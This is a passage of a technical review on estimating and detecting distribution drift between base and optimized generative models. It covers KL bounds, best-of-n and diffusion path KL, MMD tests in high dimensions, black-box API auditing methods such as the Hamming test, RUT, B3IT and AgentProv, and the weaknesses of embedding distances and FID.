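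McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee. Their estimator fits a probability model to each of the distributions involved and subtracts the resulting entropies. They tested it on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, using batches of 128 samples, for which log N is 4.85. It gave 104.2 nats, while the Donsker–Varadhan estimator gave 62.0 and MINE 34.6. They tuned every method's settings to the known answer, which would be impossible in an audit. The two lower estimates still exceed log N, but they have no guarantee, and the paper describes both methods as highly unstable.

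The equivalent for drift is to fit one language model to each set of outputs and average the difference in log-probability over the optimized outputs. This estimate can be too high or too low. It will be too high if the model fitted to the base outputs gives too little probability to unusual texts.

### Noise and bias in trained estimators

Below the log N limit, sampling noise is often the larger problem. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) studies NWJ, a relative of the Donsker–Varadhan estimator named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan. The paper shows that NWJ's variance with n base outputs is at least (exp(KL) − 1)/n, even if the network has learned the exact ratio. At a true KL of 20 nats, an auditor again needs about 5 × 10⁸ outputs to bring the standard error down to 1 nat. MINE's variance has the same lower bound in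 large samples. Both estimators average π/π₀ over base outputs, and a few rare outputs account for most of that average, much as in k3.

Reducing the variance usually introduces bias. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC), which trains a network to pick the true partner of an item from n candidates, has low variance, but its estimate cannot exceed log n. Song and Ermon's method limits the size of the estimated ratios in the average that causes the high variance. In a test on 20-dimensional data, its variance was nearly a hundred times lower than that of NWJ, with similar bias. But limiting the ratios can push the estimate above the true value, so it is no longer a lower bound. *On the Effectiveness of Hybrid Mutual Information Estimation* (2023) reduces the variance by combining neural estimators like these with fitted probability models.

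Song and Ermon also tested whether the estimates double when a second independent image is added, as they should if each image shares the same amount of information with its top half. When that amount was large, the estimates from MINE, CPC and the new method hardly rose. A drift monitor with this defect would give nearly the same reading for two independent changed answers as for one.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that classifiers have a similar weakness, often giving very inaccurate ratios once the KL exceeds about 20 nats. When two distributions barely overlap, many different ratios separate the samples almost perfectly, and the correct one has barely lower training loss than the others. In one demonstration, a classifier with a single adjustable parameter was trained on two normal distributions with standard deviations of one millionth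 and 1, and the fitted value was far from correct even with 10,000 samples. The KL of the narrow distribution from the broad one is only 13.3 nats, so classifiers can fail well below 20.

Rhodes and colleagues address this by building a chain of intermediate datasets, training a classifier on each neighboring pair, and multiplying the estimated ratios. For discrete data such as text, an intermediate sample takes some positions from one output and the rest from another. The method recovered mutual information above 30 nats. However, each classifier learns from one pair of datasets but then scores outputs from the original distributions. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this mismatch harmful in their experiments, but *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that it can cause large errors, and trains a single classifier on all the datasets instead.

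Nearest-neighbour estimators need no trained classifier, but they do need distances, so an auditor must first turn each text into a vector of d numbers. For each optimized output i, let sᵢ be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other optimized outputs, and bᵢ the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the base outputs. If bᵢ is much larger than sᵢ, the base model rarely produces outputs in that region. With N optimized and M base outputs, the estimate is

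(d/N) Σ log(bᵢ/sᵢ) + log(M/(N − 1)).

*Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) shows that for smooth distributions such as Gaussians the bias shrinks roughly as N^(−2/(d+2)), and that no method can do much better across all distributions of this kind. At that rate, halving the bias takes 64 times as many samples in 10 dimensions and 67 million times as many in 50. The variance can fall much faster, roughly as 1/N, so repeated estimates may be close to each other but wrong. *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (2026) tested the estimates and found them reliable in 6 to 15 dimensions but increasingly too low above that. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) tested several versions with up to 50,000 samples in 4 to 50 dimensions. All became less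 stable as the dimension rose, and text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions.

### The formula for best-of-n sampling

An output can win a best-of-n selection only if it is among the n draws, so its probability is at most n times its probability under the base model. Reverse KL is therefore at most log n. A more careful calculation lowers this bound by almost one nat.

Rank all possible outputs by reward, and let u be an output's percentile under the base model, as a number from 0 to 1. If no two outputs have the same reward and each has a tiny probability, u is uniformly distributed for a single draw. The winner has the highest u of n draws. The chance that all n fall below a value t is tⁿ, so the winner's u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw. The KL is the average of the logarithm of that density over winners:

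KL = log n + (n − 1) · E log u = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n for the winner.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound on the KL, though many papers treated it as exact. The percentile u determines the output, but an output with an appreciable probability covers a whole interval of percentiles, so it does not determine u. By the data-processing inequality, the KL between the outputs therefore can't exceed the KL between the percentiles.

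Their example is a base model with two equally likely outputs, one of which has a higher reward. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. As n grows, the true KL approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps rising.

| n | Formula (nats) | True KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
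| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |

The formula also doesn't depend on the reward. If every output gets the same score and the software breaks ties at random, best-of-n doesn't change the output distribution, so the true KL is zero. The formula still gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues show that the gap between the formula and the true KL is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the base model's highest probability for any single output. The formula is therefore accurate when n²δ is small. At n = 16, the gap is guaranteed to be below 0.1 nats if no output is more likely than 1 in 4,800. At n = 1,000, that limit falls to 1 in 20 million. Long free-form answers will often meet this condition, but short factual answers will not. The condition can be stricter than necessary. In tests with L equally likely outputs, the formula was accurate when n was far below L, and the true KL levelled off when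 n reached about L.

For large n, the gap depends on ε, the base probability of the output with the highest reward. Best-of-n can multiply a probability by at most 1/ε, so the true KL never exceeds log(1/ε). The formula has no such limit, and the gap eventually grows like log(nε). If the best output has a base probability of 1 percent, the true KL is at most 4.6 nats, but the formula gives 8.2 at n = 10,000.

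### A better estimate for best-of-n

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the base model's probability for the winning output, here written p. Let q = (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that n draws would all miss that output. The estimate is

q · [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − p) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q)/p].

The developer computes this for each winner and averages the results. When np is small, q is close to 1 and the estimate is close to the old formula's value. When np is large, q is close to 0 and the estimate is close to log(1/p). In the two-output example at n = 1,000, the estimate is 0.69 nats, which is correct.

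The new estimate never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound on the true KL if p is the probability of the highest-reward possible output, but a developer usually doesn't know which output that is. They conjecture that the estimate's average is still an upper bound when p is the probability of the output actually selected. Tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests support the conjecture.

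The estimator followed the true KL closely on uniform distributions with 10 to 10,000 outputs. A harder case had five outputs, the best of which had a probability of only 1 in 10,000. There the true KL levels off early, then rises again when n reaches around 10,000, which is enough draws to find the best output. The estimator reproduced this pattern on average, but single estimates can vary widely when a rare output may or may not be drawn.

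Beirami and colleagues also tried the estimator on Gemma 9B, an open language model from Google, using four hand-picked prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset. One reward favored responses to which the model assigned high probability, and another favored short responses. For prompts with few plausible answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the old formula was already loose at n of about 20, while the new estimate stayed close to the proven upper bound. Four hand-picked prompts are too few to show how often the correction matters in ordinary use, but they do show that a single value computed from n can be accurate for one prompt and badly wrong for another. Because the old formula overstates drift, published curves of reward against KL make best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

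A related selection method, "rewind-and-repeat", needs no bound. The software draws outputs until one reaches a fixed reward threshold. If a share w of base outputs would pass, each passing output becomes 1/w times as likely, and reverse KL is exactly log(1/w). The developer can estimate this from the number of attempts alone. If the first success comes on attempt M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate (zero if M = 1). The term 1/i enters the sum whenever the first i attempts fail, which has probability (1 − w)ⁱ, so the expected sum is Σ (1 − w)ⁱ/i, the standard series for log(1/w).

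### Denoising paths and final images

A diffusion model starts from random noise and makes a series of small, partly random changes until an image emerges. Many different paths, or sequences of intermediate images, can end in the same image, and the probability of that image is a total over all of them. The probabilities of a single step are much simpler because each step typically adds Gaussian noise to a mean that the network computes. If the fine-tuned and base models use the same noise variance σ² but their means differ by a distance Δ, the KL for that step is Δ²/(2σ²).

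By the chain rule, adding these terms along paths sampled from the fine-tuned model, and averaging over paths, gives the KL between whole paths. *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2024) describes this path KL as a common choice of penalty. The final image is a function of the path, so path KL is an upper bound on the KL between final images, as *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) shows with the data-processing inequality. The chain rule gives the size of the gap:

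KL(paths) = KL(final images) + average KL(paths that end in the same image).

The last term, the gap, measures how differently the two models reach the same image. If fine-tuning shifts an intermediate image by one standard deviation of the noise and later steps erase the shift, path KL is 0.5 nats even though the final images have not changed. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a similar decomposition for agents that choose actions by denoising, and notes that two policies with the same distribution of actions can have different KLs over the full process.

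In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between path KL and the KL between final samples. They studied a method for fine-tuning robot-control policies that generate actions from noise, much as diffusion models generate images. The method holds path KL near a chosen budget. In one experiment, the target was a mixture of Gaussians in 2, 8 or 16 dimensions, and the budget ranged from 0.5 to 4 nats. Across all 24 combinations, the KL between final samples was 44 to 99 percent of path KL, averaging 78 percent in 2 dimensions, 76 percent in 8 and 61 percent in 16.

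The gap was sometimes much larger on three other two-dimensional datasets. On one of them, an earlier method that does not set a budget produced a path KL of 0.16 nats and a final KL of 0.02. On the spiral-shaped swiss-roll dataset, raising the budget from 2.5 to 3.5 nats increased path KL from 2.64 to 2.72 nats, but final KL fell from 2.02 to 0.63. A higher path KL therefore doesn't always mean that the outputs have moved further. The final KLs are estimates based on 9,000 samples, so part of the variation may be noise.

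None of these experiments used images, which can have hundreds of thousands of dimensions. Dong and colleagues measured final KL by tracking how the whole sampling process stretches and compresses space, and doing this exactly takes more computation as the dimension grows. The fall in the average share between 8 and 16 dimensions is too little evidence to predict the gap in image models.

### Which bounds understate drift and which overstate it

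Valid lower bounds from samples understate drift, and the gap grows without limit as the true KL rises well above log N. A high reading is therefore strong evidence that the model has changed, but a low one is weak evidence that it hasn't. The best-of-n formula and path KL overstate drift, so a low reading is reassuring, but a high one may be a false alarm. If the permitted drift is 3 nats, a model with a lower bound of 1 nat could still exceed the limit, and one with a formula value of 5.91 nats could still be within it.

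Other sample-based estimates can err in either direction. These include raw log-odds from a classifier, differences between fitted entropies, nearest-neighbour estimates, and Donsker–Varadhan values without a confidence correction. In high dimensions, nearest-neighbour estimates and capped methods such as CPC tend to underestimate the divergence, so an auditor who relies on them is more likely to miss a large drift than to report a false one.

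## Does MMD still detect drift when the dimension is high?

MMD needs only samples, and the error in estimating it does not grow with the dimension of the data. But in high dimensions MMD can shrink towards zero while the KL between the two distributions stays the same. The estimation noise also shrinks, but more slowly, so the same drift becomes harder to detect. For text, whether MMD detects drift depends mainly on the kernel.

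### The estimator and the permutation test

Given outputs a₁, …, aₙ from the optimized model and b₁, …, bₘ from the base model, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* gives the unbiased estimate of MMD² as

[1/(n(n−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(aᵢ, aⱼ) + [1/(m(m−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(bᵢ, bⱼ) − [2/(nm)] Σᵢ,ⱼ k(aᵢ, bⱼ).

The estimate averages zero when the models are identical, so about half of such readings are negative. To decide whether a positive reading means anything, an analyst needs the null distribution, which is the spread of readings when nothing has changed. A permutation test produces it from the data:

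1. Compute the estimate on the real outputs.
2. Pool all n + m outputs, label n of them at random as "optimized" and the rest as "base", and compute the estimate again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 1,000.
4. Raise an alarm if the real estimate exceeds 95 percent of the shuffled ones.

If the models are identical, the real labels are just another random labelling, so the false-alarm rate is about 5 percent in any dimension. High dimension affects the test's power, its probability of detecting a given drift.

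### A drift that stays the same while MMD shrinks

Suppose the base model's outputs are vectors of d independent numbers, each normally distributed with variance 1. Training shifts the mean by a vector μ and changes nothing else. The KL is |μ|²/2 in either direction, whatever the dimension. The analyst uses a Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / (2γ²)),

whose bandwidth γ sets how far apart two points can be and still count as similar.

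The difference between two outputs of the same model is normal with mean zero and variance 2 in each coordinate. If the outputs come from different models, the difference has mean μ instead. Averaging the kernel over such a difference gives

(γ²/(γ²+2))^(d/2) · exp(−|μ|² / (2(γ²+2))),

with μ = 0 for outputs of the same model. Two same-model averages minus twice the cross-model average give

MMD² = 2 (γ²/(γ²+2))^(d/2) · (1 − exp(−|μ|² / (2(γ²+2)))).

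This is a special case of a formula in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, by Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues. The median heuristic, a common rule for choosing the bandwidth, sets γ to the median distance between outputs, which here is proportional to √d. With γ² = d and |μ| = 1, MMD² falls from 0.033 in 10 dimensions to 0.00037 in 1,000, while KL stays at 0.5 nats.

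The fall in MMD² does not by itself show that the test has become weaker, because the null distribution also narrows. Gao and Shao (2021), in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, give an exact formula for its variance. With n outputs from each model, the standard deviation is approximately √8 · V/n, where

V² = E k(a, a′)² − 2 E k(a, a′) k(a, a″) + (E k(a, a′))²

and a, a′ and a″ are independent outputs. For the Gaussian example, every term has a closed form. With 100 outputs from each model and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the results are as follows (the power comes from a normal approximation):

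| Dimension | KL (nats) | MMD² | Null standard deviation | Ratio | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.033 | 0.0032 | 10 | above 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0036 | 0.0010 | 3.5 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.00037 | 0.00033 | 1.1 | 0.30 |

From the first row to the last, MMD² falls by a factor of 89 and the noise by a factor of 10. In high dimensions, the ratio of MMD² to the noise is about n · KL/√(2d), so the number of samples needed for a given power grows roughly as √d. For 80 percent power, an analyst needs about 80 outputs from each model in 100 dimensions, 230 in 1,000 and 710 in 10,000.

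An analyst who already knew the direction of the shift could project the outputs onto it and would need only about 13 outputs from each model, whatever the dimension. MMD needs more because the direction is unknown. If this kind of shift can occur in any direction, the number of outputs needed to detect it grows at least on the order of √d for every test.

Other changes take far more outputs to detect. In another of Reddi and colleagues' examples, one coordinate has variance 4 instead of 1. The KL is 0.81 nats, more than in the mean-shift example, but MMD² falls as 1/d². By the same calculation, reaching 80 percent power takes about 1,200 outputs from each model in 100 dimensions and 33,000 in 1,000 dimensions.

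### Why dimension once seemed harmless

Some early simulations found that the power of MMD hardly fell with dimension. Reddi and colleagues trace this to how the simulated drift grew as dimensions were added. One influential experiment shifted every coordinate by 1, so the KL was d/2, which rises from 5 nats in 10 dimensions to 500 in 1,000. Each added dimension brought new evidence of a difference, which made the problem easier. With γ² = d, MMD² stays between 0.27 and 0.29 over that range. Another experiment shifted only the first coordinate, and power fell quickly as the dimension grew.

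Reddi and colleagues propose comparing MMD's power across dimensions using "fair alternatives", pairs of distributions whose KL stays constant as the dimension grows. KL is a suitable measure because it limits how well any test can tell two distributions apart. On these pairs, MMD's power fell as the dimension grew in all their simulations and at every bandwidth tested. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) reports the same decline for several competing tests.

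The simulation that best resembles a language model depends on the kind of drift. If training changes the whole style of writing, longer texts contain more evidence of drift, just as higher dimensions do with the shift (1, 1, …, 1). If training changes one claim in a long answer, the KL stays about the same however much unrelated text surrounds the claim, so the fair alternatives are the better guide.

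The guarantee that the estimation error shrinks as 1/√n in every dimension also caused confusion. The guarantee is correct, but a small error is useful only if it is small compared with MMD² itself. With a million outputs from each model, the version that Reddi and colleagues quote bounds the error at 0.019 with 95 percent confidence, which is 50 times the MMD² in the 1,000-dimensional example. The actual error is well below this bound, but the guarantee doesn't establish whether the test can detect the drift.

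Some software also computes a biased estimate that includes comparisons of each output with itself. In the 1,000-dimensional example with 100 outputs from each model, these comparisons add 0.013 to the estimate, which is 34 times the true MMD². A developer who plots the biased estimate without a null distribution would see mostly this constant. The permutation test removes the problem because the shuffled estimates contain the same excess. Reddi and colleagues saw no visible difference in power between the biased and unbiased estimates.

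### Bandwidth

A bandwidth that is too small makes all outputs look unrelated, much as the exact-match kernel does on long texts. With γ² = 1, MMD² in the mean-shift example falls from 0.0013 in 10 dimensions to about 4 × 10⁻²⁵ in 100.

Too large a bandwidth lowers the MMD value but not necessarily the test's power. In 1,000 dimensions, raising γ² from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces MMD² from 0.00037 to 0.00001, but the null spread shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio of MMD² to the null spread stays at 1.1. However, a kernel with such a large bandwidth compares little more than the two means. Because the value depends on the bandwidth, two MMD readings are comparable only if they use the same kernel and bandwidth. If software resets the bandwidth to the median distance at every checkpoint, the change in bandwidth alone can move the curve.

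No single rule for choosing the kernel bandwidth is best. In Reddi and colleagues' simulations, the median heuristic gave the highest power for shifted Gaussians. For shifted Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, much larger bandwidths worked better with a Laplace kernel.

### Which differences remain detectable

Later theory studies MMD as the dimension d and the total number of samples N grow together. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers kernels that depend only on the distance between two points, with a bandwidth near the median distance. In high dimensions, the squared distance between two random points, divided by d, is nearly constant. Over such a narrow range, the kernel is almost a straight line as a function of squared distance. If it were exactly straight, MMD would compare only the means. Its slight curvature makes MMD sensitive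 to differences in variances and covariances too, and even smaller deviations from a straight line make it sensitive to differences in higher moments (averages of third and higher powers, which describe skewness and tail weight).

The faster N grows relative to d, the more of these differences the test can detect:

- If N grows more slowly than √d, it detects only differences in the means and in the total variance.
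- If N grows more slowly than d^(3/2), it detects differences in the means and covariances.
- If N grows more slowly than d^(7/2), it detects differences in the first four moments.

These are growth rates, not exact cut-offs. In 1,000 dimensions, √d is about 32, d^(3/2) is about 32,000, and d^(7/2) is about 30 billion. A general-purpose kernel can in principle detect any difference, but on high-dimensional data with realistic sample sizes it mostly detects differences in means and covariances.

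Gao and Shao make fewer assumptions about the data and ask when the test's power approaches 1. If the squared distance between the means, or the difference in total variance, is proportional to d, N can grow at any rate. If only the covariances differ, their conditions require N to grow faster than d raised to an exponent between 1 and 3, depending on the size of the difference. If the means and covariances both agree, the exponent is between 3 and 5. These conditions are sufficient but perhaps stricter than necessary. An earlier analysis by Zhu and Shao found that MMD has no useful power against some of the same covariance differences. Gao and Shao point out that the results are compatible, because the dimension grows faster than the sample in the earlier analysis and more slowly in theirs.

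Their paper also replaces the permutations with a direct estimate of the null standard deviation. Dividing the MMD² estimate by it gives a score that is approximately standard normal when nothing has changed. A developer then doesn't have to recompute the test a thousand times at each checkpoint, but the approximation needs both many samples and many weakly dependent dimensions.

To recover power, Cui, Li and Song (2025), in *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis*, split MMD into contributions from separate directions in the kernel's feature space and keep only the leading ones. Small samples estimate these directions well, but the many trailing ones add mainly noise. In their simulations, this test had higher power than existing MMD tests, particularly in high dimensions and with unequal sample sizes. It would miss a drift that lies entirely in the discarded directions.

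### String kernels for text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, apply MMD to text from commercial interfaces (APIs). Their auditor wants to know whether a service that advertises an open model really returns that model's outputs. For 25 prompts and answers of 50 tokens from Llama 3, there are about 10²⁵⁷ possible pairs of prompt and answer. Their kernels give a score of zero to answers to different prompts and compare answers to the same prompt in one of three ways:

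- The one-hot kernel is the exact-match kernel under another name.
- The all-substrings kernel counts the sequences of tokens that the answers share, of every length.
- The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which both answers have the same token.

With enough samples, the one-hot and all-substrings kernels can detect any difference, but the Hamming kernel misses some because it compares only how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the base model answers two questions with "yes yes" or "no no" equally often, and the optimized model answers with "yes no" or "no yes" equally often. "Yes" appears half the time in each position for both models, so the Hamming MMD is exactly zero, even though the models never give the same pair of answers.

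The Hamming kernel still works better with small samples. The one-hot kernel needs repeated answers, and ten answers per prompt may contain none. The Hamming kernel has one feature for each token at each position, about 6.4 million, and most of the probability falls on a few tokens per position. Two answers that agree at only 12 of 50 positions contribute to the estimate.

Gao and colleagues tested five models against altered copies of themselves. Some copies were quantized (their parameters were stored with fewer bits), and others carried a watermark, a slight bias in token choice that makes the text recognizable later. The Hamming test had a median power of 77.4 percent with an average of ten answers per prompt from each model and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. It also lost less power than the one-hot test as answers grew from 1 to 50 tokens.

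The median hides large differences between models, as these powers at ten answers per prompt show:

| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | Watermarked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

A power of 0.06 is about the same as the false-alarm rate, so a negative result for Gemma gives almost no evidence about whether the model was quantized to 8 bits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) similarly found that the power of the Hamming test stayed below 0.2 for quantized versions of smaller models.

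The Hamming test was also weak at distinguishing copies with 16-bit parameters from the 32-bit originals. Its power rose only slowly as the number of answers approached 100 per prompt, while other tests could reach full power. The 16-bit copies apparently differ from the originals mostly in ways that token counts at each position do not capture. A kernel that works with little data can thus miss some differences, and more data may not fix this. An auditor with a large budget can also run a kernel that detects every kind of difference but needs more data before it detects any. A more sophisticated kernel does not guarantee high power. One based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, had a power of only 0.15 against the 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B.

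### Fine-tuning and live services

Ordinary fine-tuning is closer than quantization to optimization for a reward. Gao and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning it at a small learning rate on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or computer code. After one pass through the data, only 42 optimization steps, the Hamming test on Wikipedia prompts had a power above 50 percent, even for the model trained on code. Full fine-tuning evidently changes a model's behavior well outside the material it trains on, which helps an auditor who doesn't know which prompts to choose.

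The researchers then audited 31 endpoints (access points for one model at one company) that nine companies offered for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Many services return characters instead of tokens, so the test compared characters, which reduced its power. To avoid penalizing ordinary 16-bit copies, the researchers flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. The test flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than one dollar.

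They also used the MMD estimate to measure distance. On the Wikipedia task, one company's version of Llama 3 8B was as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a larger MMD did not always mean a larger loss of quality. On coding problems, MMD explained about 39 percent of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints. In some pairs, both versions failed nearly every problem but in different ways, which gave a high MMD and almost no difference in accuracy.

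A flagged endpoint may also run the right model on different software. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found large MMD values between instances of the same model and attributed them to differences between the programs that run it. As with KL, a developer can avoid this by using the same program and settings for both models.

### Tests that need fewer queries

Several later tests need fewer queries than the Hamming test because they replace the full text with something simpler. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced the rank-based uniformity test (RUT), which reduces each answer to a single number. It requires a local copy of the reference model. The auditor finds each token's rank in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, then averages the logarithms of these ranks to score the answer. For each prompt, the auditor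 scores one answer from the service and many from the reference model. If the models are identical, the service's answer is equally likely to fall at any percentile of the reference scores. The auditor then applies a standard uniformity test to the percentiles from all prompts.

With the same number of queries to the service, RUT had higher power than the Hamming test to detect quantization, hidden jailbreak prompts, fine-tuning and complete replacement of the model. Part of the advantage comes from RUT's greater access to the reference model. According to *DiFR* (2025), RUT typically uses 100 local answers per prompt and needs the reference model's probabilities, while the Hamming test needs only samples. RUT misses any change that leaves the distribution of average log-ranks the same.

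Other methods test a single token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the token probabilities that some services return, and detects changes as small as one step of fine-tuning at a fraction of the cost of other tests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gets similar sensitivity without those probabilities. Its method, B3IT, searches for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token, and queries them at a very low temperature, which exaggerates differences between the model's token scores. If training raises one of two tied scores by 0.05, that token's probability rises from 50 to 51 percent at temperature 1, but to 99 percent at temperature 0.01.

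B3IT finds border inputs by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the services in the study. On a benchmark of small changes, B3IT matched methods that use token probabilities and cost about one-thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only outputs. Chauvin and colleagues also tried it on 131 live endpoints.

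This sensitivity is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a supposedly fixed model has changed. It is less useful during training, when the developer already knows that every update changes the parameters. A broken tie at a border input does not show how far or in what direction the model's ordinary answers have moved.

### AgentProv and the choice of tools

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the exact-match kernel, but on data that repeat. It studies models that call software tools. Each of 20 test situations offers several tools that would do the job equally well, such as three calendars for scheduling a meeting, and the auditor records which one the model picks. Most situations have only four to six possible outcomes, including no tool call and a malformed call, so fifty queries per situation give a usable estimate of each frequency. As in the two-answer example,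 MMD² is the sum of squared differences between the two models' frequencies. The auditor obtains the null distribution by shuffling labels within each situation.

AgentProv's test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models and raised no false alarms when comparing a model with itself. The Hamming test and RUT also distinguished every pair, so AgentProv's advantage over them is not in telling these models apart. The number of queries per situation mattered more than the number of situations. With 20 situations, the test detected 66 percent of the pairs using five queries per situation, 94 percent using ten and 99.8 percent using 25. Tripling the number of situations to 60 raised the five-query figure only to 69 percent.

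The researchers kept the model the same and added a hidden system prompt, as many companies do. They tried five models with three prompts each, ranging from a single space to about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. AgentProv reported a different model in 1 of the 15 cases (7 percent), an MMD test on neural embeddings of the answers in 3 (20 percent), RUT in 8 (53 percent) and the Hamming test in 10 (67 percent).

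Wang, Zhao and colleagues count all of these as false positives, which is right if the question is whether the company has replaced the model. But a system prompt can change the distribution of outputs, and a drift monitor that responds to such a change has detected real drift. AgentProv raises no alarm here because it ignores changes in wording. It could also miss training that made a model more flattering without affecting its choice of calendar.

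The paper's results on fine-tuned models support the same conclusion. Three Hermes models share the same conversational fine-tuning but have different base models. Each model's tool choices were closer to those of its own base than to those of the other Hermes models. AgentProv can therefore identify a model's base even after conversational fine-tuning, but a monitor for the effects of that training would need test situations in which the model's answers change.

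## How much does the reading depend on the embedding?

An embedding distance compares vectors, not the texts or images themselves. If the encoder (the network that produces the vectors) gives two outputs the same vector, a model can replace one with the other and the distance will not change. The data-processing inequality implies that neither more samples nor a better distance formula can recover what the encoder discarded.

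The sentences "Take 5 mg twice a day" and "Take 50 mg twice a day" share a topic, a tone and almost all their words, as do "This is safe during pregnancy" and "This is not safe during pregnancy". An encoder that mainly captures topic and style will therefore place the sentences in each pair close together. If training raises the share of 50 mg answers from 1 to 50 percent, and all other answers are 5 mg, reverse KL is 1.61 nats, as in the earlier two-answer example. The MMD is 0.49 · √(2 − 2s), where s is the kernel similarity between the embeddings of the two answers. That is 0.69 when s = 0, 0.07 when s = 0.99, and zero when s = 1.

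Real encoders vary in how close together they place such pairs. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, cite earlier findings that language models such as BERT can be insensitive to negation, word order and names. They also negated a growing share of the sentences in a text and checked whether each metric's score kept falling. They do not list negation as a blind spot, but a metric could pass this test even if its score fell only very slightly. A developer worried about negations or doses can write a few hundred such pairs, embed them, and check whether they lie further apart than harmless paraphrases do.

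### The Fréchet distance

The most widely used embedding distance for images is the Fréchet distance. The analyst computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the optimized model's embeddings, and the corresponding μ₀ and Σ₀ for the base model. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The squared distance is

‖μ − μ₀‖² + Tr( Σ + Σ₀ − 2(ΣΣ₀)^(1/2) ),

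where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a single feature this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If an encoder places the two dosage answers one unit apart on a line, the result is 0.49² + (0.50 − 0.10)² = 0.40. If it places them a tenth of a unit apart, the result is 0.004.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) applies this formula to 2,048 features from Inception-v3, a network that classifies photographs. Most studies of FID compare a generator's images with real photographs, so a low value counts as good. Drift monitoring uses the base model's outputs as the reference instead of photographs.

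The FID formula equals the true Fréchet distance when both sets of embeddings are normally distributed. Otherwise it can be too low, because two distributions can have the same mean and covariance but different shapes. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) compared a two-dimensional normal distribution with a mixture of four normal distributions, moving the four components apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed. The formula gave zero throughout, while MMD rose at every step. In the same paper, three standard tests rejected normality for the Inception embeddings of 30,000 photographs, with p-values of practically zero.

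In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started with random noise and adjusted 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features matched those of real ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID from the reference photographs was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for a separate set of 512 real photographs. By this measure, the noise was closer to the reference photographs than other real photographs were.

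MMD with a suitable kernel avoids the Gaussian assumption, but some popular kernels also miss some differences between distributions. Kernel Inception Distance (KID) is an MMD on Inception features with a polynomial kernel of degree three. Chen notes that its true value is zero whenever two distributions have the same averages for all products of up to three features.

### Bias in small samples

The real photographs scored as high as 58.6 because the formula is biased upward in small samples. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, explain why. FID is a curved function of estimated means and covariances. Errors in those estimates average zero, but their squares do not, and the curvature turns the squares into a bias. With N generated images, the expected reading is approximately

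FID(N) = FID(∞) + K/N.

Chen's data fit this rule. Two sets of real images from the CIFAR dataset had an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. Multiplying each reading by its sample size gives roughly 49,000 in both cases.

A Gaussian example shows how the bias depends on the dimension. Suppose two identical models produce embeddings with d independent features, each normally distributed with variance 1, and the analyst draws N outputs from each. When N is much larger than d, the expected reading is about

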